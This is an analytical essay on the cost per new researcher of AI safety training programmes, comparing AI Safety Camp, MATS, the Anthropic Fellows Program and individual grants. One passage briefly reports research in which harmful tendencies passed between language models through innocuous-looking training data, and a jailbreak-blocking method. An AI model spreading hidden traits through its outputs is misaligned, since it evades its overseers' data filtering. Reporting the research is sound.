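While raising money for its tenth edition, AI Safety Camp told donors that it created one new AI safety researcher for about $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. It called this a preliminary result of an impact assessment it had commissioned from Arb Research, a consultancy. Arb Research later disclosed that two of its directors were alumni of the camp with friends in the community. Sam Holton, who had no such connection, did the investigation, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the report before publication.

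Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is more careful than the appeal's figure might suggest. Arb looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Arb then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

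The estimate rests on only eight people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent, even if the assessors judged every case correctly. They also surveyed all 249 past participants, but only 24 replied. Four of those said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate would be 1.6 per cent.

Holton settled on 5 to 10 per cent, and gave himself a 70 per cent chance of being right. He assumed 100 participants a year and a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000, which gave four possible costs per new researcher:

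| Budget | 10 per cent become researchers | 5 per cent become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The range in the appeal comes from the two middle values. It leaves out the case in which the camp is expensive and few people become researchers, though the assessment does not rule it out. Elsewhere in its report, Arb Research compares the camp with paying an existing researcher, using a cost of about $40,000 per new researcher, which is above the range donors saw.

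It is worth checking the range against the camp's own full budget for 160 people:

$313,000 ÷ 160 = about $1,960 per person

$1,960 ÷ $30,000 = 6.5 per cent

$1,960 ÷ $12,000 = 16 per cent

At that budget, the claim is true only if between 6.5 and 16 per cent of participants become researchers because of the camp. The upper end is double the rate the assessors found. The next table shows the cost per new researcher at other rates under both the planned and actual budgets, assuming 160 participants in each case.

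| Share who become researchers because of the camp | New researchers | Cost each at $313,000 | Cost each at $189,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 per cent | 26 | $12,000 | $7,400 |
| 10 per cent | 16 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| 7.9 per cent | 13 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| 5 per cent | 8 | $39,000 | $24,000 |
| 2 per cent | 3 | $98,000 | $59,000 |

If the true share is 2 per cent, the camp produces about three new researchers, and at the full budget each costs three to eight times what the organisers told donors. For the share to be that low in the editions the assessors tracked, about six of the eight people they identified would have had to enter the field anyway. That is possible, since most applicants to such camps are already interested in the subject. At the tenth edition's actual cost, the camp would be within the claimed range if the share were anywhere from about 4 to 10 per cent. The organisers'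 claim is therefore fairly reasonable for a cheap camp but optimistic for an expensive one.

These cost differences greatly change the score on the Center for AI Safety's scale. The rough estimate of 75 quality-adjusted research years per $1 million was based on a cost of $30,000 per researcher. At $15,000 it would double to 150, close to the score for a talented scientist's salary. At $98,000 it would fall to about 23, close to the score for the summer course the Center abandoned. Any of these scores would fall by half if a newcomer needed three more years before doing useful research.

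The assessors did not judge the quality of anyone's research, and a single publication was enough for someone to count as a success. They named Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, as typical of the eight who did. Redwood is a well-regarded research group, so if he is typical, the camp's successes are better than the low standard suggests.

A new researcher also needs a salary. Arb Research estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's records that a year of one person's research cost about $80,000. If a company or government pays that, the camp's donors get the later research at no extra cost. If the same donors have to pay, the camp costs little compared with the salary, so they should care more about how good the researcher is than about whether the camp cost $15,000 or $30,000.

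Holton guessed that creating researchers was worth slightly more than giving more money to established ones, but said this would change if the field was short of money rather than people. AI Safety Camp told donors that the main shortages had shifted to money for salaries and people who can manage organisations. It argued that donors should keep the camp running anyway, because restarting it later would cost more than maintaining it. That was a good argument when money was tight. Funding has since grown very quickly, so new researchers are easier to pay, but they still need someone to manage them.

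### The dispute over whether to fund it

Supporters of the camp mostly point to its low cost. A former participant who had also done MATS guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper, and thought this easily made up for its smaller effect on him. Jay Bailey, commenting on the same appeal as Mir, called the camp the most effective way he knew to turn money into AI safety talent, though he said he was going on impressions and had not done a calculation.

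The camp also reaches people whom more selective programmes miss. Team members can live anywhere and keep their job or degree, while MATS expects people to work full-time. One alumnus recalled that the 2018 camp accepted about 80 per cent of applicants, and MATS about 3 per cent in 2023. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp with Ellen, argues that hundreds of people beyond those MATS accepts are worth training. Some of the camp's alumni later got into MATS, which she takes as evidence that the camp finds people before MATS can recognise them.

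Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the camp has got worse and that closing it would probably be slightly good. He argues that its early results are no longer representative and that it has recently done more harm than good, though he is not very confident of this. Much of his objection concerns Ellen, who runs the part of the camp devoted to stopping or slowing AI development. Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly everything people can) safe, and Habryka considers Ellen's arguments for this badly confused. He said he knew of people who had hesitated to join the camp because of Ellen.

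Other people had milder doubts. Austin Chen of Manifund made a small donation but didn't like the polarisation he thought campaigns to pause AI would cause. He also wondered why the usual donors weren't interested. Chris Leong, a grateful former project lead, wanted the organisers to filter projects more strictly, because newcomers can't easily tell which ones are worth their time.

Linsefors replied that the camp accepts a wide range of projects on purpose. Every project must plausibly explain how it could reduce the danger from AI, and the organisers are strictest about rejecting projects that might do harm. Beyond that, they let project leads follow their own ideas, since nobody knows which approach will work. She expects any one critic to dislike most of the projects, and different critics to dislike different ones. She said she would not have rejected any project that Ellen had accepted.

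Linsefors pointed out that funding had become scarce across the field after FTX collapsed, so a lack of donors was weak evidence of a decline. Bushnaq considered the 2022 camp excellent and noted that Ellen was already making the same arguments then. He also thought the usual funders had underestimated the camp from the start. Ellen said Open Philanthropy had not funded it because the camp didn't fit its programmes, a short application in 2023 had failed, and he had publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies.

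Habryka is right that the camp has changed. Project leads have replaced the established mentors of the 2022 camp, and Linsefors has gone back to research. The share of projects aiming to stop or pause AI development rose from about one in six in the tenth edition to about one in three in the eleventh, for which AI Safety Camp reported 10 such projects alongside 19 accepted by the other organiser, Robert Kralisch. A donor who values this work may see the shift as an improvement, but the results of the fourth to sixth editions are still a poor guide to what a donation would buy now.

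This doesn't mean the camp has become less effective. The critics have no better data on recent editions than the organisers do, and some of the old data may make the camp look worse than it is. Ellen considers the fourth edition, one of the three the assessors tracked, among the weakest, because the organisers had little money and had to move it online in a hurry. For the tenth edition, AI Safety Camp (2025) reports papers, follow-up grants and moves into full-time work. Repeating the tracking study with people from the ninth and tenth editions would be much more informative than collecting more testimonials, and it could cover almost three times as many people as the original 101.

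The organisers have accepted some of the criticism. Kralisch turned down 12 of the 31 proposals he assessed for the eleventh edition, and AI Safety Camp promised to examine the assumptions behind projects more rigorously. The organisers also changed their position on earmarked donations. In an exchange that AI Safety Camp published under its appeal, a reader asked whether donors could pay for technical research without paying for advocacy. Ellen replied that this could cause conflict within the camp, and that more than half of the organisers' time went on work that all projects shared. A later appeal invited earmarked gifts of $5,000 or more, and donors earmarked $15,000 of the first $20,000 for projects to stop or pause AI. Earmarking has limited effect because a gift to one part of the camp can free unrestricted money for the other.

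Professional evaluators disagree as well. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked three panels to assess applications. Its Main Track recommended nothing for the camp and $289,000 for MATS, while its Freedom Track recommended $200,000 for the camp and nothing for MATS. Two of the three people on the Freedom Track had already publicly praised the camp. One was Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped run the AI Alignment Prize and whose endorsement appears in the camp's appeals. The other was Nell Watson, who had received the camp's support for her own projects. The fund published only the total for each track, so outsiders can't tell whose views decided the recommendations.

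### Bootcamps, courses and weekend sprints

Other short formats give people less time on a project of their own. ML4Good runs bootcamps of about eight days for around 20 people, with free teaching, meals and accommodation. Participants do 10 to 20 hours of preparation and usually pay for their own travel. Its alumni have gone on to MATS, the European Commission and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Like the camp's list of jobs, this shows that some participants do well, but not how many, or whether they would have done so without the bootcamp.

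A residential bootcamp has to pay for housing and food, unlike an online camp. In an invented example, a residential bootcamp costs $2,000 per person, or $40,000 for 20 people. If one of them becomes a researcher because of the bootcamp, the cost is $40,000 per new researcher. If only one bootcamp in three produces such a person, the cost rises to $120,000. Because the groups are so small, an organiser would need results from many bootcamps to estimate the average cost reliably.

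Other short formats include the ARENA training course and Apart Research's weekend research sprints. A course can teach skills that a camp assumes people already have or leaves them to pick up, and a weekend sprint lets someone try the work at almost no risk. But a weekend is too short to show whether a person can keep going for months when a project isn't working. Three months at 10 hours a week, or about 130 hours, is a much better test.

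People also combine these programmes. One alumnus told Arb Research that he left his job, spent four months on a camp project while taking an introductory safety course, attended MATS twice and then became an independent researcher on a grant. The camp, the course, MATS and the grantmaker could each count him as a success. If each had spent $20,000 on him, each could report one new researcher for $20,000, although the combined cost was $80,000.

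## What do fellowships and individual grants produce for the money?

A camp can give people a first try at research for about $1,200 each, but most of them need months of paid time before they can produce much. Fellowships and individual grants pay for that time. MATS, which calls itself the largest fellowship in AI safety, has published figures for its costs and results, although the figures aren't always consistent.

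### How MATS works

MATS pairs each fellow with a mentor, who might work at an AI company such as Anthropic, a nonprofit such as Redwood Research or a government institute. For summer 2026, MATS offered 12 weeks of research in Berkeley, in London or online, depending on what the mentor preferred. Each fellow got a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and MATS paid for housing, meals and travel. A research manager on MATS's staff helps fellows plan their projects, meet deadlines and get more out of their mentors.

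About three-quarters of fellows stay for a funded extension of six to 12 months, which is when many of them finish their research. In its review of the spring 2024 extension, MATS reports that fellows had only begun to build momentum in the main programme, which then lasted ten weeks, and were far from having publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only stage at which they produced work that outsiders could judge. Dividing the cost of the first 12 weeks by the number of MATS papers therefore understates the cost per paper.

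The terms also change between cohorts. For autumn 2026, MATS cut the main programme from twelve weeks to ten and set the stipend at $5,000 a month and the computing budget at $8,000 a month. That gives each fellow about $18,000 of computing, 50% more than in the summer. MATS also went from two cohorts a year to three, and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to start organisations.

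### What does one fellow cost?

Ryan Kidd, who co-runs MATS, told donors that each additional fellow costs $40,800. If that covers the summer 2026 package, $27,000 goes to the stipend and computing, leaving $13,800 for everything else. Twelve weeks of housing and meals in Berkeley could easily use up most of that, so the figure probably includes very little of the cost of permanent staff and offices. That is reasonable for a marginal cost, but the full cost per fellow must be higher.

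Dividing the money MATS receives by its number of fellows gives one estimate of the full cost. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash gifts totalling $20.9 million for 2025. About 96 per cent came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money. MATS was supporting about 200 fellows a year, so it received roughly $104,000 for each. But it was also raising money to expand, and may have kept some of those gifts for later cohorts.

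MATS's 2024 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, implies a much lower figure of less than $46,000 per fellow. MATS reported spending $2.9 million that year, including $1.3 million on staff. Its winter cohort alone had 63 fellows, and a summer cohort followed.

This is almost certainly too low, because other funders paid some of the costs. MATS reported no grants to individuals that year, so the stipends may have come from elsewhere. Fellows who wanted to join the spring 2024 extension also had to find their own funding, generally through individual grants from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy.

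In October 2024, Coefficient gave $709,567 to another nonprofit, AI Safety Support, to extend the research of up to ten MATS mentors and fellows, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2026). That is at least about $71,000 each.

The full cost per fellow can also be estimated from the published terms. The table below assumes that 75 per cent of fellows take an extension and that an extension costs $13,000 a month, which is the combined stipend and computing budget for autumn 2026.

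| | Six-month extension | Twelve-month extension |
|---|---|---|
| Main programme | $40,800 | $40,800 |
| Extension, for each person who takes one | $78,000 | $156,000 |
| Extension, averaged over all fellows | $58,500 | $117,000 |
| Total per fellow | $99,300 | $157,800 |

The lower total is close to the estimate from the 2025 gifts, so $100,000 per fellow is a reasonable working figure. It could be too high if fellows don't spend their whole computing budget, or too low because it leaves out the computing credits that companies donate, the mentors' time, what the fellows could have earned elsewhere and much of the cost of permanent staff.

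At $100,000, a MATS fellow costs about 80 times as much as a participant in AI Safety Camp's tenth edition. The former participant's guess that the camp was 50 times cheaper was therefore not far off.

### Papers, jobs and new organisations

In about four years, 446 fellows have worked with more than 100 mentors and co-authored more than 150 papers. That is roughly one paper for every three fellows, or $300,000 per paper at today's cost per fellow. The true cost is probably lower, because earlier cohorts may have been cheaper and recent fellows haven't had time to finish their papers. But this estimate leaves out the salaries of co-authors paid by others, and many of the papers presumably had such co-authors.

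Other researchers have cited the papers more than 7,400 times, an average of almost 50 citations each. MATS also reports an h-index of 37, meaning 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each. Other people in the field clearly notice the fellows' work, but citations are a poor measure of whether it makes AI systems safer. A paper may also attract citations more easily if a famous mentor's name is on it.

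MATS tells applicants that about 80 per cent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10 per cent have co-founded startups in the field. Kidd limits both figures to people who took part before 2025, and counts founding a new team as well as a new organisation. MATS has about 200 fellows a year, so the figures may describe only around 250 of the 446. Leaving out people who have just finished is sensible, but the limit matters because a cohort of 100 in 2022 would have competed for jobs with far fewer other graduates than one in 2026.

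The best-known organisation on MATS's list is Apollo Research. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". AI Safety Camp also counts two of Apollo's founders as alumni, so both programmes may be claiming credit for the same success.

If 80 per cent of MATS fellows end up in the field, the programme costs about $125,000 per fellow who does. Excluding those who would have got there anyway would raise that figure. AI Safety Camp's tenth edition cost about $24,000 per new researcher if 5 per cent of its participants changed careers because of it. MATS would cost $100,000 per new researcher even if every fellow entered the field because of the programme. The case for MATS therefore has to be that its alumni are much better researchers, that they start sooner, or that the research they do as fellows is valuable in itself.

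MATS has also been fairly open about fellows who struggled. About five months after the spring 2024 extension, it heard from 18 of the 36 participants. Of those, 11 were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work, and three had no job. A third were independent researchers, many of whom would presumably need another grant soon.

Most of the 36 had hoped to join one of the leading AI companies, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. One person joined such a company, in a technical job outside safety. MATS blamed the results partly on the shortage of safety jobs, and regarded the unemployment as a partial failure of its own career support. The field has much more money now, so later cohorts may have done better.

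Three-quarters of the group published a paper, blog post or piece of code. According to MATS's summary, 57 per cent of those publications were accepted at a conference, which would be 43 per cent of the whole group. But according to a later section of the review, 57 per cent of the whole group had a peer-reviewed paper. Even the lower figure is respectable for people new to a field, but the discrepancy is a reminder that organisations often write these reviews quickly and without an outside audit.

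### The alumni survey

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, a little over a quarter of the number of past participants. Answering was voluntary, and people with good news are usually more willing to answer.

The results are in a write-up of internal data from MATS (2026), dated 10 May, which is mainly about how MATS selects fellows. It was written with access to applications and mentors' evaluations, and it ends with recommendations for the next round. It names no author or publisher, so it isn't clear whether MATS has checked or approved the conclusions. According to the write-up, the survey should be treated as an upper limit on the programme's success.

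The employment figures are unusable because they conflict. In the table, which covers 106 of the respondents, between 83 and 100 per cent of each cohort work at an AI safety organisation, with an overall figure of about 95 per cent. The summary below the table gives a range of 50 to 80 per cent or more.

Another column lists about 81 per cent of the same people at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems. For both columns to be right, the two groups would have to overlap almost completely. The column also lists all 18 people from the newest group at a frontier lab, although they had only recently finished the main programme and many were probably still on MATS's extension. It lists all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension at frontier labs too, whereas MATS's own follow-up had found only one person at such a company. Some of them may have moved since,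 but a coding error is more likely.

The publication and funding figures look more believable. The next table groups the cohorts in MATS's survey into older and newer ones.

| Since taking part in MATS | 73 people from older cohorts | 33 people from the two newest cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Published anything | 77 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Published at a leading conference | 40 per cent | 18 per cent |
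| Received further funding | 58 per cent | 21 per cent |

Time probably explains most of the difference. A funder who judges a fellowship within a few months of its end could miss half or more of the publications. The older figures may also be too high, since someone who left research in 2024 has little reason to fill in the survey. However, the analysts counted a missing answer as a no, which lowers the figures.

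Alumni also said what they had gained from MATS, naming better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times, a mentor's reference 21 times and one-to-one support from staff 13 times. Skills were the most common single answer, but the CV, connections and references together came up more than twice as often. The write-up's conclusion that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials is therefore true only when those answers are combined.

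If a fellowship mostly makes people more skilled, the field gains their extra skill wherever they end up. But a better CV or a good reference may only decide which of two equally good applicants gets a job. These can still be valuable when employers would otherwise overlook someone, such as a physicist who knows no one in the field. The survey doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### A fellowship run by an AI company

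Anthropic runs its own fellowship, in which people do four months of full-time research under its staff. The stipend is $3,850 a week, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, and the company provides about $15,000 a month for computing. MATS also pays for housing and meals, which makes up a little of the difference in stipends.

| | MATS, summer 2026 | Anthropic Fellows Program |
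|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | Four months |
| Stipend | $15,000 | About $67,000 |
| Computing | $12,000 | About $60,000 |
| Stipend and computing per week | $2,250 | About $7,300 |

More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent have published work from the fellowship and over 35 per cent later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. The stipend and computing alone cost $127,000 per fellow, so if exactly 65 per cent published, the cost was at least $195,000 for each fellow who did. In one earlier cohort, more than 80 per cent produced papers. The share may be lower for the whole programme because quality has fallen as the programme has grown, or because some recent fellows have not finished.

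Some of the work has been influential. In one project, fellows made a language model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers contained no reference to them. The effect also occurred with harmful tendencies and persisted after careful filtering of the data, but it appeared only when both models shared a base model. The result is useful to anyone who trains one AI system on another's output, which is now common.

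Another fellow found a method that can block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. The company's reliance on the method is better evidence of value than a count of papers, although only Anthropic can say how well it works.

The four-month fellowship also lets the company assess potential hires. It has hired at least 70 of the fellows, and a single bad hire in a senior research job could cost it more than a stipend. A charitable funder doesn't get this benefit, and one that shares AI Safety Camp's doubts about jobs at AI companies might even count those hires against the programme.

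The company also offers tracks in reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems performance, according to USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Work in these areas could make AI systems more capable without making them safer. It isn't clear whether the program's published results include people on those tracks, so the results may not be directly comparable with those of MATS.

### How large are individual grants?

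The Long-Term Future Fund's lifetime average grant was a little over $40,000, but a few large grants pulled that figure up. Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)*, which compiles other organisations' records, gives a median of $25,000. It also reports that in 2023 the fund granted $6.67 million and accepted 19.3 per cent of applications. MATS made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or roughly 5 per cent. Many people who want a fellowship would never think of applying for a grant, so the fund's higher acceptance rate doesn't mean its grantees are weaker.

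Some grants paid for a lot of work relative to their size. In 2022, a grant of $13,000, less than MATS pays a fellow for 12 weeks, covered six months' salary for someone to translate AI safety writing into Russian. Longterm Wiki also lists $20,000 in 2019 to study complex systems for lessons about AI safety, and $40,000 in 2020 for someone to work on strategy and alignment while retraining for a new career.

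How many people got grants also depended on when donors gave. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants totaling $875,150. After applications closed, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived, and the managers reopened them for two weeks. EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), which covers the next round, lists only 13 grants totaling $415,697. An applicant that summer may have had worse odds than one with an equally good idea in the spring.

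The visible overhead on a grant is small. Part of the fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share evaluations. Its usual fees are 3 per cent for the platform and 2 per cent for evaluators, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, or $2,000 in total on a $40,000 grant. MATS spent 44 per cent of its recorded 2024 budget on staff, but its staff give fellows a good deal of help, while grantees get almost none from evaluators.

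The new Transformative AI Fund usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely gives more than $300,000. Its seed money of about $0.9 million would cover only 11 grants of $80,000, the middle of its usual range. EA Funds expects most grants to achieve little and a few to justify the rest. It plans to publish quarterly reports that include assessments of impact, which would improve on the scattered evidence available now.

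The new fund has no track record to judge yet. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, chose to rely on the old fund after an evaluation in 2023, but doesn't think that conclusion applies to the new EA Funds team. It will probably evaluate the new fund in early 2027.

### What happened to 23 grants

The most useful follow-up of individual grants is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which looked at 23 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, at least two years after the money went out. He left out five more because he felt he had a conflict of interest. He quickly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for. He contacted few people because that would have made the review much more expensive.

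| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, met or beat expectations. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent, which is lower than his table suggests. The fund spent about $73,000 per success if the six grants he could find little about all failed, and $47,000 if they all succeeded.

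These six were also the largest on average and received 36 per cent of the money. Sempere first assumed that a lack of visible results meant failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that the work existed but was unpublished or hard to find. Grantmakers could settle many such cases by asking for a one-page report at the end of each grant.

A grant could also count as a success without doing much good, because Sempere judged grants against expectations. One $50,000 grant went to a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rational thinking and effective altruism. The organiser reported that the money had kept the centre open until it could support itself, and by 2021 it was holding eight to 12 online events a week. Sempere judged the grant to be as successful as expected. That rating doesn't show whether the events helped AI safety, and the fund's remit at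 the time was much broader than AI.

Sempere's other published example is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming Miles received a similar grant every year, Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view. He rated the grant more successful than expected but pointed out that nobody knew how many viewers had become researchers or donors. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters, so he might have carried on without the grant, perhaps more slowly.

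Sempere noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do did much better than others. If that holds more widely, funders should look first for people who have shown they can do the work, in a camp, a contest or their spare time, though this favours those who can afford to work unpaid first.

He shared the other assessments with some of the fund's managers but did not publish them. A bad public review can embarrass a named person who took a sensible risk, and a review based on a quick search can easily be wrong. Fellowships largely avoid this problem because they can report that 17 per cent of a group are out of work without naming anyone. This may be one reason there is more public evidence about fellowships than about grants.

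### Twelve weeks with a mentor or nineteen weeks alone

Excluding computing, the main MATS programme costs about $28,800 per fellow. Arb Research estimated that one person's research costs $80,000 a year. At that rate, $28,800 would support an independent researcher for about 19 weeks. The fellowship funds about seven fewer weeks of research, but it also provides a mentor, peers, a research manager, and free housing and meals.

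For most newcomers, a fellowship with a mentor looks better than an individual grant. According to MATS, 38 per cent of fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme called mentorship the most valuable part. A newcomer working alone can easily spend 19 weeks on a question that doesn't matter or that someone else has answered, and a good mentor might notice this in the first meeting. A grant from a respected fund also looks good on a CV, but it doesn't come with a reference from someone who has watched the person work.

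However, fellows have less freedom than grant recipients to choose what they study. Applicants to MATS choose particular mentors, who usually take people for their own line of research. At Anthropic, mentors propose projects, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. Someone with an unusual idea may not find a mentor who wants to supervise it, and a project like Miles's videos would not fit a research fellowship. Grants are especially useful for this kind of work.

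Fellowships also require people to be in a certain place at a certain time. About 45 per cent of fellows in the spring 2024 extension worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. Visitors could do independent research in London for up to six months, but the US typically limited them to three months at a time. Applicants to the summer 2026 programme had to apply by 18 January for a June start.

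People can apply to the EA Funds programme at any time, which helps those who have just lost a job or had an idea. This advantage disappears if the fund takes months to decide. EA Funds has warned that its decisions will be slow at first, and recognises that people who can't wait may take a safe job or start a PhD instead.

The MATS extension combines features of a fellowship and an individual grant. Fellows see their mentors less often and work more independently, but can keep their research manager and contact with their peers. Sara Price, one of the fellows, called the extension the most valuable part of MATS because it gave her more time to explore and to work with people from other groups. Others found the independence harder and had trouble with motivation.

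The extension is also much cheaper per month, because fellows already have a project and need less help. At $5,000 a month, a year's stipend would cost $60,000, compared with about $125,000 for a year of the main programme, both excluding computing. This suggests using fellowships for people who are still learning to choose and carry out a project, and grants for those who have already done so. But nobody has tracked similar people through fellowships and grants to compare them, and the independent researchers who left MATS in 2024 worried about how long their funding would last.

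## Whose time does each mechanism use, and what is it worth?

MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026, so roughly 2,080 of its 2,200 applicants spent time applying without getting an offer. The programme's budget doesn't include that time, just as a contest's budget doesn't include the time of losing entrants or volunteer judges.

### The full-cost formula

A funder can estimate the full cost of a mechanism by adding this time to the money:

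Full cost = money spent + (applicants' hours × a) + (judges' hours × j) + (mentors' hours × m) + (organisers' hours × o)

The letters stand for the value of one hour of each group's time, and contest entrants count as applicants. An hour is worth whatever the person would otherwise have produced with it. To an AI safety funder, an hour of a safety researcher's working day is therefore worth a lot, while an hour that a student would have spent watching television is worth nothing to the field, although it is still worth something to the student.

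Hours that the budget already pays for add to the cost only if they are worth more than the pay. If a programme pays a mentor $100 for an hour that would otherwise have produced $300 worth of research, the formula adds the other $200.

Some of these hours also produce something useful. Most of the work on a rejected application is lost, because few people read it again. But a losing contest entry may be a dataset or blog post that others can build on, and the funder can subtract its value from the cost.

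### A prize with 40 entries and a fellowship with 2,200 applicants

The first round of the AI Alignment Prize drew about 40 entries for $15,000. Assume that each entry took 40 hours and that an entrant's hour was worth $50. (Arb Research's estimate of $80,000 for a year of research comes to $40 an hour.)

40 entries × 40 hours × $50 = $80,000

On these assumptions, the entrants' time was worth more than five times the prize money. If three judges also each spent an hour on every entry, at an assumed $150 an hour, judging would add $18,000 and bring the full cost to $113,000.

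Six entries won, so the 34 losing entries took $68,000 worth of time to write. If those entries were worth half that, the contest wasted $34,000 worth of time.

For the fellowship, assume that each MATS applicant spent ten hours:

2,200 applicants × 10 hours = 22,000 hours, or 11 working years

At $50 an hour, the applicants' time is worth $1.1 million, or about $9,200 per offer. A fellow costs roughly $100,000, so counting that time adds about 9 per cent to the cost.

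Selecting in stages saves some of this time. According to an analysis of MATS's selection data, only about 600 people reached the last of three stages, in which they applied to particular research streams. If the early stages took four hours and the whole process 20, applicants spent about nine working years in total, compared with 22 if everyone had completed all three stages.

The next table applies the same method to a camp and to individual grants. It assumes that 160 people each spend 130 hours on a camp, and that a grant application takes 15 hours and succeeds 19.3 per cent of the time, as at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023.

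| | Money spent | Unpaid hours (assumed) | Value at $50 an hour | Time as a share of money | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize with 40 entries | $15,000 | 1,600 | $80,000 | 530 per cent | Research and writing |
| Camp for 160 people | $189,000 | 20,800 | $1.04 million | 550 per cent | Research and learning |
| Fellowship with 120 places | $12 million | 22,000 | $1.1 million | 9 per cent | Applications |
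| 100 grants of $40,000 | $4 million | 7,800 | $390,000 | 10 per cent | Applications |

Participants supply most of the resources for prizes and camps, which makes both look cheap. They spend their time doing research or learning to do it, whereas rejected applicants mostly fill in forms. If the camp's newcomers would otherwise have done no safety work, their 20,800 hours take almost nothing away from the field.

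A large prize could also be expensive to run. At the low end, Rethink Priorities budgeted $1 million for an alignment prize's purse and $10 million for running costs. It also pointed out that a salary buys close to full-time work, while a prize may buy ten hours of someone's spare time.

### How long do grant applications take?

The hours in these examples are guesses, but researchers have measured application time in other fields. In March 2012, Australian scientists submitted 3,727 proposals to the country's main scheme for medical research. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed applicants and estimated that each proposal took an average of 34 working days. The total was 550 working years, worth AU$66 million in salaries, or 14 per cent of the scheme's budget. Since only 731 proposals succeeded, applicants did about nine months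 of work for every grant awarded.

Spending more time on a proposal didn't seem to help. People who spent ten more days were, if anything, slightly less likely to succeed, though the difference could easily be chance. Applicants with several proposals couldn't predict which of their own would win. The survey relied on 285 volunteers' memories of how long they had worked, but their success rate matched that of all applicants. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) likewise found no link between time spent and success among astronomers and psychologists applying for federal grants. These applicants' proposals took an average of 171 hours.

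British figures are similar. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, estimated that an application to two research councils used £24,445 worth of time, while the average request was £849,030. Only 23 per cent succeeded, so the cost per pound awarded was much higher than the cost per pound requested:

£24,445 ÷ £849,030 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 13 per cent

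Applicants bore 89 per cent of this cost, reviewers 7 per cent and panel members 4 per cent. If the success rate halved, the 13 per cent would double.

In the same survey, 85 per cent of applicants said that applying had helped them develop new collaborations, and 80 per cent said it had improved their thinking. So applying can be useful even for people who are rejected. But only about one person in ten responded, and people who have just spent weeks on a proposal may want to see some good in it.

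Shortening the application form does not always save applicants time. In 2014 the Australian scheme cut its applications from about 100 pages to 50. *The impact of a streamlined funding application process on application time* (Barnett, Graves and colleagues, 2015) found that the average time spent on an application then rose from 34 days to 38. Applicants still preferred the new form, perhaps because they could spend more of their time on the science. They were competing with each other, so anyone who saved a day on paperwork had a reason to spend it improving the research plan.

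*Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes a smaller Australian scheme that cut applicants' time to about a week per proposal and gave decisions within eight weeks. But it awarded only AU$1.2 million over four rounds, funding 21 of 228 eligible applications. Applicants therefore spent about 1.4 days for every AU$1,000 awarded, compared with 0.3 days in the main scheme. A funder that makes small grants and rejects most applicants can waste a lot of their time even with a very short form.

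### Why competition uses up time

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, offer an explanation. In their model, scientists know how good their ideas are but the funder doesn't. Each scientist chooses how strong a proposal to write, in order to maximise:

(v + v₀) × P(x) − (1 − k) × c(v, x)

Here v is the scientific value of the idea, and v₀ is the career benefit of winning a grant. P(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins. The term c is the research the scientist gives up to write the proposal, and k is the share of that loss they recover because writing sharpens their ideas.

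The funder can tell good ideas from poor ones because a strong proposal is easier to write about a good idea. But when there are fewer grants than good ideas, the people with good ideas compete with each other, so they either work harder for the same chance of winning or do the same work for a smaller chance.

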